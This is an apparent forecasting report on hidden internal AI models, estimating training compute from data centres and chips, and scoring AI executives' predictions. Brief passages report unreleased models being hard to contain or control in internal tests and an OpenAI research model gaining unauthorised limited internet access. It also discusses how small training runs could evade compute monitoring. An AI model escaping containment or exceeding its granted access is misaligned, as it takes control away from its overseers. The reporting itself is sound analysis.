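Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the gap between internal and public models could widen. When they wrote in August 2025, OpenAI had just released GPT-5 but was holding back for months a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition.

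Delaney and Acharya argue that some of the most important AI systems may never be released. AI models are getting better at the work of engineers and researchers. A model that can do this work is valuable inside the company, and selling access would give competitors the same tool, so the developer has a reason to keep it private. If the model helps to build a better one, that reason becomes stronger with each generation. As an early example, they mention a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and offers only to its engineers.

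*Beware delaying public deployment* describes *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which only the leading company and a few senior government officials see the intelligence explosion, while the public has models that are months behind.

Developers pay for chips partly with revenue from their models, so a company that stopped selling its best models to keep them secret would have less to spend on the next. It could avoid this loss by selling a weaker model and keeping the best for its own researchers, but only as long as no rival sold something better.

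Shlegeris largely agrees about the long run but expects competition to shrink employees' advantage in the near term. Later, one company might pull ahead because its AIs speed up its research, and a company confident of its lead would have less need to release anything. An assessor could look for a developer that is clearly ahead, credits AI with much of its progress, and releases models more slowly than before.

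The gap can also widen in capability while staying the same in months. If AI progress became twice as fast, 2.5 months would bring as much progress as five months did before. An assessor therefore has to convert the months into index points at the current pace.

### The models held back in autumn 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, is the broadest account so far of unreleased models. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep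 future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and some fear that executives will put profit before safety, so they may have wanted to raise the alarm. But there are many of them, and public evidence supports their main claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI's loss curve includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that stronger models exist. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

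The report counts against the view that competition forces developers to release models early. Competition has that effect only if a rival is ready to release something better, so when both leading developers hold back their best models, each puts less pressure on the other. This may not last. Jackson sees huge incentives for Google, SpaceXAI and Meta to release their latest models despite safety concerns.

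The report is much weaker evidence against the figure of 2.5 months, because the public has learned about several of these models without being able to use them. Model 2's test results came out in August. If Anthropic adopted the model after Mythos 5, that was at most a few months after staff started using it. Outsiders also learned something important about another internal model from the Riemann proof. They could learn roughly how capable a model is within three months and never get access to it.

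Delaney and Acharya were right that developers would keep some very capable models internal. But the sources in the Axios report blame safety problems, whereas the hidden-frontier argument relies mainly on competitive advantage. The difference matters for forecasting. A company can end a safety delay by fixing the problem or building a safer model from the same base, but it may never have a reason to release a model it holds back for its usefulness in research.

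There is also some evidence of the competitive motive. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." But a company might keep its research results confidential and still sell the model. Mowshowitz considers several possible reasons for not releasing Model 2, including that it is highly specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release.

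Leaving out internal models can change the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a chart of Anthropic's capability scores and thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that. Including the recent internal models raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace. This change is small compared with METR's uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, but the added points are the newest and so matter most for a forecast.

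For December 2026, it seems reasonable to allow one to three months for outsiders to learn roughly how capable a major internal model is. The gap before public release needs a separate estimate with no upper limit, because some models may never be released. Both judgements rest on a handful of cases from two companies.

### Where the dates mislead

**Partial releases.** Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, so independent researchers generally could not use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card* describes a single model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and goes only to a few trusted partners. The release gap for ordinary coding ended when Fable 5 came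 out, but most people still don't have access to the model's advanced cyberattack capabilities. An assessor measuring the gap for both needs a separate public release date for each.

People can also use a model without knowing which model it is. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on an early version of GPT-4 in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. Bing's users could see that the chatbot was good but could not attribute the improvement to GPT-4.

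The public release date also depends on the country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. To place the public frontier, the assessor should use the date a model first became generally available in any country. A British regulator that wants to know when British citizens could use a model needs the British date.

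**Several versions of one model.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and he didn't specify which he meant. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version and six to nine months if he meant the October one.

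Similarly, Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview in February, but most of the published results are for the final version, so the six-week figure slightly overestimates how long staff had a model with those scores. Newer versions can also be worse at some things. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview got 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 got 50.3% and Model 2 got 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz.

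Sometimes there is no single date of staff access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company first gave to staff on a limited basis. OpenAI paused access when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, then restored limited access with closer monitoring. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) recounts that mathematical work with this model led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The start of the first limited use is the best date for what the model could do, but the pause also matters when estimating the model's effect on OpenAI's research.

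A record of only released models leaves out the longest gaps, including those for models that never come out. Suppose a developer's staff have had access to five major models. The public got three of them one, two and three months after staff did, and the other two are still internal after four and six months. The average gap for the released models is two months. For all five, the median is three months, and the average will be at least 3.2 months even if the company releases the last two today. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they count those patients' survival time so far as a minimum. An assessor can treat unreleased models the same way, but only if their existence is known.

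Counting every internal model would be just as wrong. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya. Many of these were probably experiments or minor variants. A sensible rule is to include an unreleased model only if staff used it heavily and it was the company's best in at least one important area. Model 2 qualifies, even though Anthropic calls it exploratory.

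An OpenAI employee may have no idea what Anthropic's staff are using, and companies also keep some information from their own employees. Still, Shlegeris thinks that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from an outside researcher's to the chief executive's. Employees can also misjudge what competitors know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about using RL to teach models to reason in writing, but wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew.

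Someone who interviews insiders should therefore make a separate estimate for each company. If OpenAI's best internal model is two months ahead of the public frontier and Anthropic's is four, the industry's internal frontier is four months ahead, and the average of three months is wrong for both companies. Examining the companies over the same period also helps. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the AI agents they used internally from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's staff started to use Mythos Preview during that period.

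## Estimating training runs from chips, power and data centres

An assessor can use release dates to learn about the models developers already have, and hardware to learn about the next one. Large AI data centres need permits and are visible during construction, so outsiders can estimate their computing capacity before anyone trains a model there. Estimating how much of that capacity will go into one model is much harder.

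### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI (2025) launched a public hub on the largest US data centres in November 2025, when several sites were about to need a gigawatt of power each. Epoch's researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports and social media, then look for them in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched for newly cleared land, found a large patch with buildings on it, and compared the buildings with known Amazon ones in Indiana.

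An AI data centre looks like a warehouse with cooling equipment, a row of diesel generators and a substation. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. The generators supply electricity during power cuts, and the substation connects the site to the grid. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when the land has been cleared and the roofs are on. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires sharper commercial images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

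Permits add details that images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners need an air-quality permit, and local governments often put the application online. The application may list the number and power of the generators, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Permits are among the best evidence of what a company intends to build, although companies change their plans. Some of the largest sites also now have far less backup power than they use at their peak. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, so most of its projections extend only two or three years ahead.

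Chip shipments provide a separate check. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The computing power shipped was double that of the previous quarter, though the number of chips rose only about 65%, because the newer chips are faster. Epoch AI assumes chips enter service about one quarter after they are sold, so most of these would be running around the end of the year.

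Other groups do similar work, but not all of it is public. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data centre model to companies, whereas Epoch AI publishes its method.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI starts from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Its researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and number of fans. They then calculate the power available to the computers (IT power) and the number of chips:

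IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the servers and network)

For many chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power draw by 1.74 to estimate the IT power it needs. A hypothetical 1,000-watt chip would need 1,740 watts, so a site with 174 megawatts of IT power could power 100,000 of them. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site contains, it infers the type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

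The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure implied by a permit. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, their six estimates of the power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147.

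Estimates based on cooling equipment can also be badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed because that was far too much for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its researchers tuned the cooling model on some of the same data they used to check it, so the errors at new sites may be somewhat larger.

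Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem than inaccurate estimates. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing, and standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious outdoor fans to count. Even at a well-studied site, outsiders may not know who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms.

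Growth rates are less sensitive to these gaps than totals, as long as the share of missing sites stays roughly the same. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, in a series that contains ten past observations and five projections. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Together, these figures suggest that the leading developers' capacity is growing three- or fourfold a year.

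### The formula for training compute

To get from chips to the size of a training run, an assessor multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

Suppose that a developer uses 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the developer achieves 40% of the peak. The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

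100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The table varies three of the inputs. The range for chips uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, and the other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 71,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^26 |

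The three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high, so the uncertainty from them is smaller than the sevenfold gap between the outer columns. But peak speed is also uncertain, because it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI rates data centres by their 8-bit speed because it believes most leading training runs use that format. If a developer trains with 16-bit numbers instead, an estimate based on the 8-bit speed will be about double the correct figure.

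Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and may overtake a run already under way. Increases in run length have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On the trend Epoch AI found, runs would reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Growth in the compute of the biggest models may then slow from fivefold a year to just under threefold, which is what remains after removing a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

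### How developers divide their chips

The formula gives a ceiling if an assessor enters all of a developer's chips, because no developer uses them all for one run. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centres for experiments, training and serving users, and RL and internal use of models also need chips.

The ceiling can be very high. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 operations in 90 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak, which is 40 times the central estimate in the table.

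Anthropic has provided the best public evidence on how a developer divides its compute between R&D and serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and that the company estimated less than a third went to serving customers. This fits what Bengio and colleagues found for AI companies in general, and it sets an upper limit on the customers' share for one developer. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations could differ a little because cheap and expensive chips may do different jobs.

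There is less evidence on what happens within R&D. Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute and research done by AI took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Outsiders cannot work out from these figures how much went to the main pretraining run. Anthropic reported the allocation partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can verify the total, because it has to match a certain number of buildings and chips, but they cannot check the split in the same way.

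Experiments probably take up a large part of a developer's total compute. Transformer reports that the big companies use a lot of theirs to find out which training recipes work best.

RL's share has grown since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that RL for o1 had used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. It also found that RL compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That growth could not last long, since even the slower rate means a 250-fold increase in a year, but it was enough to make RL a major use of chips.

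These shares can change an estimate a great deal. If the developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier example uses two thirds of them for R&D, and a third of those for the main run, the run has about 22,000 chips and the estimate falls from 3.1 × 10^26 to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The two-thirds share is roughly in line with Anthropic's filing, but the one-third share is a guess, and assessors have no public source from which to measure it.

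*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish every two weeks how it was divided among uses, with an outside auditor to check the figures. Outsiders would then have reliable figures for how much computing capacity was used to serve customers, used for R&D that does not make models more capable, or left idle, but they would not learn the size of the next model, because the "capabilities R&D" category would combine experiments, data generation and the main training run. An auditor with access to the logs could add up the main run's chip-hours.

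### Kaplan's correction

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations in training, and many had used considerably less. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish confirmed the total included reinforcement learning.

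Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of leading models from public data, replied with a revised guess. Nesov had thought that Anthropic initially trained the Claude Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, but now guesses 25,000 H100s and 16-bit numbers. Assuming 40% of peak speed for 90 days, the formula gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the old guess and 7.8 × 10^25 for the new one. The new estimate is a quarter of the old one because it assumes half as many chips running at half the speed, and outsiders could not observe the number of chips or their speed.

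Nesov notes that "most" of the year's models could leave out the biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov discusses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for the original Fable 5, which would be compatible with everything Anthropic has disclosed. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that Anthropic's best public model used less than 10^26. The correction applies only to Anthropic. It gives some reason to suspect that estimates for OpenAI and Google are also too high, but neither company has supplied a comparable figure.

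Anthropic has argued since June for applying AI laws to smaller training runs, so the disclosure suits its policy position. But a false figure would be risky, because the disclosure is a specific claim about many models and the company plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to internal data.

Also in the LessWrong thread, backslashN worries about proposed international agreements such as Plan A, which would let researchers publish new algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If a leading model needs fewer chips than Plan A assumes, more clusters could exploit those algorithms. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

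Satellite tracking is good at finding the sites that could train far larger models than today's, but it cannot rule out a run the size of most Claude models. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips, if each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of it. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, the run needs about 56 megawatts of IT power, so it would fit in a data centre small enough for Epoch AI to miss.

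### What compute reveals about ability

Even an exact figure for training compute would leave an assessor unsure how capable the model will be, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

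Epoch AI explains that analysts make such an estimate by placing models on a common scale of ability, finding out how much compute developers used for each, and calculating statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute. They attribute the rest to better software. The method relies on the public compute figures that Kaplan calls too high. The yearly rate of software progress would still be right if outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor. But if they overestimated the newest models most, they have attributed some of the software gains to extra compute, and the true rate is higher than sixfold.

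A model's ability depends roughly on the product of compute and efficiency, which researchers call effective compute. Suppose a developer's next run uses four times as much compute as its last, and a year of newer methods makes it six times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 24 times as high. An assessor who can see only the hardware would expect a fourfold increase. Even if the assessor saw no growth in hardware, they would still have to expect a sixfold increase from the newer methods.

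Kaplan's correction implies that anyone who thought Anthropic had used four times as much compute as it had, and who knew how good the resulting models were, must have underestimated Anthropic's efficiency by a factor of four. At a sixfold improvement a year, that is about nine months of algorithmic progress. The error affects forecasts of Anthropic's next models, though not estimates of those already released, whose scores were public, because Anthropic has better methods than the assessor supposed and more room to train a larger model on chips it already has.

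Applying one efficiency figure to every developer would also be a mistake. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

Efficiency may also depend on the size of the run. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which a new model design saves only about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. If real methods behave like this, small public experiments will understate what a large developer gains from them. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data.

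RL complicates the total further, because an operation used for RL can add far more ability than one used for pretraining. Epoch AI warned that adding pretraining and RL compute would underestimate reasoning models. An assessor who has a figure for each should keep them separate.

Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. 凤凰网 reports that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since it is also needed for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Data centres may therefore be a better guide to how fast a developer can do research than to the size of its next model. A company that triples its chips can run many more experiments, even if its final training runs hardly grow.

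### Delays and pauses

Satellite images can show when construction stops. Epoch AI saw that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site had paused in January 2025, and concluded that the phase would open late. But a developer with working data centres may also decide not to start a training run, which satellite images cannot show.

Amodei announced such a decision for Anthropic on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, so many of the chips stayed in use. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and no outsider could detect that wait either.

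Nesov guesses that the delayed run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10^27. On the usual assumptions, it would need the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for 90 days. Broadcom shipped four times that much computing power in a single quarter, so the guess is plausible given the hardware supply. If the run starts in January and lasts 90 days, pretraining will end in April, and RL and safety tests will follow. A forecaster who knew the size of the data centres but hadn't heard about the delay would have put each of these dates at least six weeks too early.

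The six-week delay may set back AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A developer that starts a run later can use more capacity and better methods. If capacity doubles every seven months, the developer has about 15% more of it after six weeks. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, its methods are about 23% more efficient. Together these raise the run's effective compute by about 40%, provided that research continues at full speed during the delay.

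OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. A satellite image of the Abilene data centre from late September would have shown the same cooling units as one from a month before. A thermal camera on a drone might detect a drop in heat, but only if OpenAI left the chips idle instead of giving them to other teams or to users.

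An eleven-day pause would reduce the compute used in a 90-day run by about 12% if the developer did not extend the run. That is tiny compared with the fourfold error in Nesov's first guess for Opus, so pauses of this length hardly matter when estimating a model's size. They matter more when estimating its date, and longer pauses could matter a great deal. An assessor who works from hardware should treat the day enough chips are running as the earliest possible start, and allow more time for a late start than for an early one. Allowing at least two months seems sensible in late 2026, with both leading developers stopping or delaying work for safety reasons.

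## Testing executives' dated milestones and claims of speed-up

Executives see the loss curves, internal scores and training schedules that outsiders lack, and they sometimes say in public what they expect and when. Such a remark may reveal a private forecast, or it may be salesmanship. An assessor can find out how much a speaker's remarks are worth by treating each one as a forecast and keeping score:

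1. Record the exact words and the date, from a transcript or recording if possible.
2. Write a test that the statement could fail, specifying the company and the measure.
3. Set a date for judging it before anyone knows the outcome.
4. On that date, score it.
5. Ask what the speaker gains from being believed.

### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). A photo caption in Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" and presented the twelve-month claim as a firm prediction.

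Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, charitably assumed that the prediction meant Anthropic's own code and counted only lines merged into a shared codebase. In October 2025, seven months after the prediction, Greenblatt estimated AI's share at about 50%. Including scripts that people run once and discard would have raised the estimate closer to 90%. Amodei had recently told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly.

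The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Greenblatt reads Amodei as giving a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. It didn't, so the score is:

(0.65 − 0)² ≈ 0.42

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so Amodei did worse than if he had said 50%. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because a good forecaster who says 65% should still be wrong about a third of the time. The average over many forecasts is more informative.

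Amodei's prediction looks better in hindsight. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The true share may be higher, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work. Anthropic came near 90% about 14 months after the prediction, roughly three times the midpoint of Amodei's range. An outsider who believed the prediction but allowed for a long delay would have been much closer than one who dismissed it.

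Looser statements from the company gave higher figures. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming behind Anthropic's products at 90%. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, said the same month that it was "pretty much 100%". Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, so an assessor should compare them only with figures that also count such code.

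As a prediction about all software, it was clearly wrong. Developers surveyed for DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* said AI had written 27.4% of their merged code. The share had nearly doubled by the second quarter of 2026, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, but even twice 27.4% is only about 55%. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source software and found that 5.32% of changes in July 2026 disclosed AI involvement. That figure is a minimum, since many developers use AI without disclosing it.

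### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* described the two dates as aims, while The Information reported that Pachocki made a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected. "Plausible" could mean a 30% chance, whereas "expected" suggests more than 50%.

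OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Six months before the deadline, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* had described a harder goal, a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries.

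OpenAI's own measurements show that by mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved. Their success rates had risen since January, but over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

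An assessor could fairly record the milestone as met by OpenAI's definition and leave the stricter version undecided. Altman, however, told developers on 29 September that "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

It would be better to write the test for the second goal now. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes a definition of the planned researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects." A suitable test might require the system, by 31 March 2028, to finish most projects that would take a skilled researcher a month, with no human correction before the final review. Outside researchers would grade a random sample. OpenAI's intervention rate is a useful early indicator. If people still have to step in on most day-long tasks in mid-2027, the assessor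 should lower the probability.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can do long tasks on their own. Greenblatt turned this into a test in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The prediction clearly fails if, at the start of July 2027, it is obvious that AI cannot run AI research and development with virtually no human help, cannot do the same for remote scientific work at most companies in most relevant fields, and cannot automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

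Amodei's own statements have mostly pointed to later dates. In the March 2025 interview, he gave Council on Foreign Relations members a range of two to four years, with 70% or 80% confidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he allowed that the milestone could be considerably further off than one or two years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he thought it likely if scaling laws continued for another year or two.

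| Statement | Wording | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "late 2026 or early 2027" | around January 2027 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | two, three, maybe four years | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | as little as one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028, or considerably later |
| Amodei, June 2026 | likely after a year or two more of scaling | June 2027 to June 2028 |

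The company's official date was therefore earlier than any date in its chief executive's range that month. By June 2026, the middle of Amodei's range was December 2027, almost a year later than the company's official date but about three months earlier than the middle of his March 2025 range.

In late 2025, Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance and worked out what should happen first if it was right. AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September, and would virtually replace them by December. The first step happened roughly on time, since Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic's research engineers in April was 1.75 times. By September, AI would also usually complete engineering tasks that would take a person many months. OpenAI's intervention figures suggest that its agents, at least, were far from that.

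The prediction is still open in December 2026. An unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which meets the mathematical part of Anthropic's definition, so Greenblatt's 6% now looks too low. But the prediction still seems more likely to fail than to come true. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January, which leaves little time to finish it before July. The best internal models may not be public by then, so outsiders may have to judge the result late. If Anthropic meant a 50% chance, as Greenblatt assumes, it will score 0.25 either way. Greenblatt will score 0.004 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true.

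### xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. He was wrong, as the longest measured time horizon at the end of 2025 was about five hours, and only on software tasks. Musk has since predicted that xAI will match its rivals in 2026 and then leap "light-years" ahead, according to a headline on MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's site. An assessor can test the first part of that prediction by comparing the companies' best ECI scores on 31 December. Anthropic holds the record at 174, and xAI has less than four weeks to catch up. The second part can't be tested because it has no date or unit.

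Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. If he meant doing the whole job, he was wrong, because the best agents still failed half of the five-hour tasks in METR's tests. If he meant writing much of such an engineer's code, the prediction came true at some companies. He did not specify, so the prediction should count for little as either a hit or a miss.

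Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that there was about a 50% chance of human-level general AI by 2030. Because he gave a probability and a date, an assessor doesn't have to guess what a word like "plausible" means, but the forecast is too distant to help with next year's models.

### Claims of speed-up

Companies' claims about how much AI speeds up their own work should be tested in the same way. Anthropic reported in an article that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The article also compares current output with 2021–2025, a period that includes the first months of the increase.

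Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. Kwa assumes that researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, that their code output has since risen by a factor M, and that AI does not help with the rest of their work. The simplest economic model then gives:

researcher speed-up = M^β

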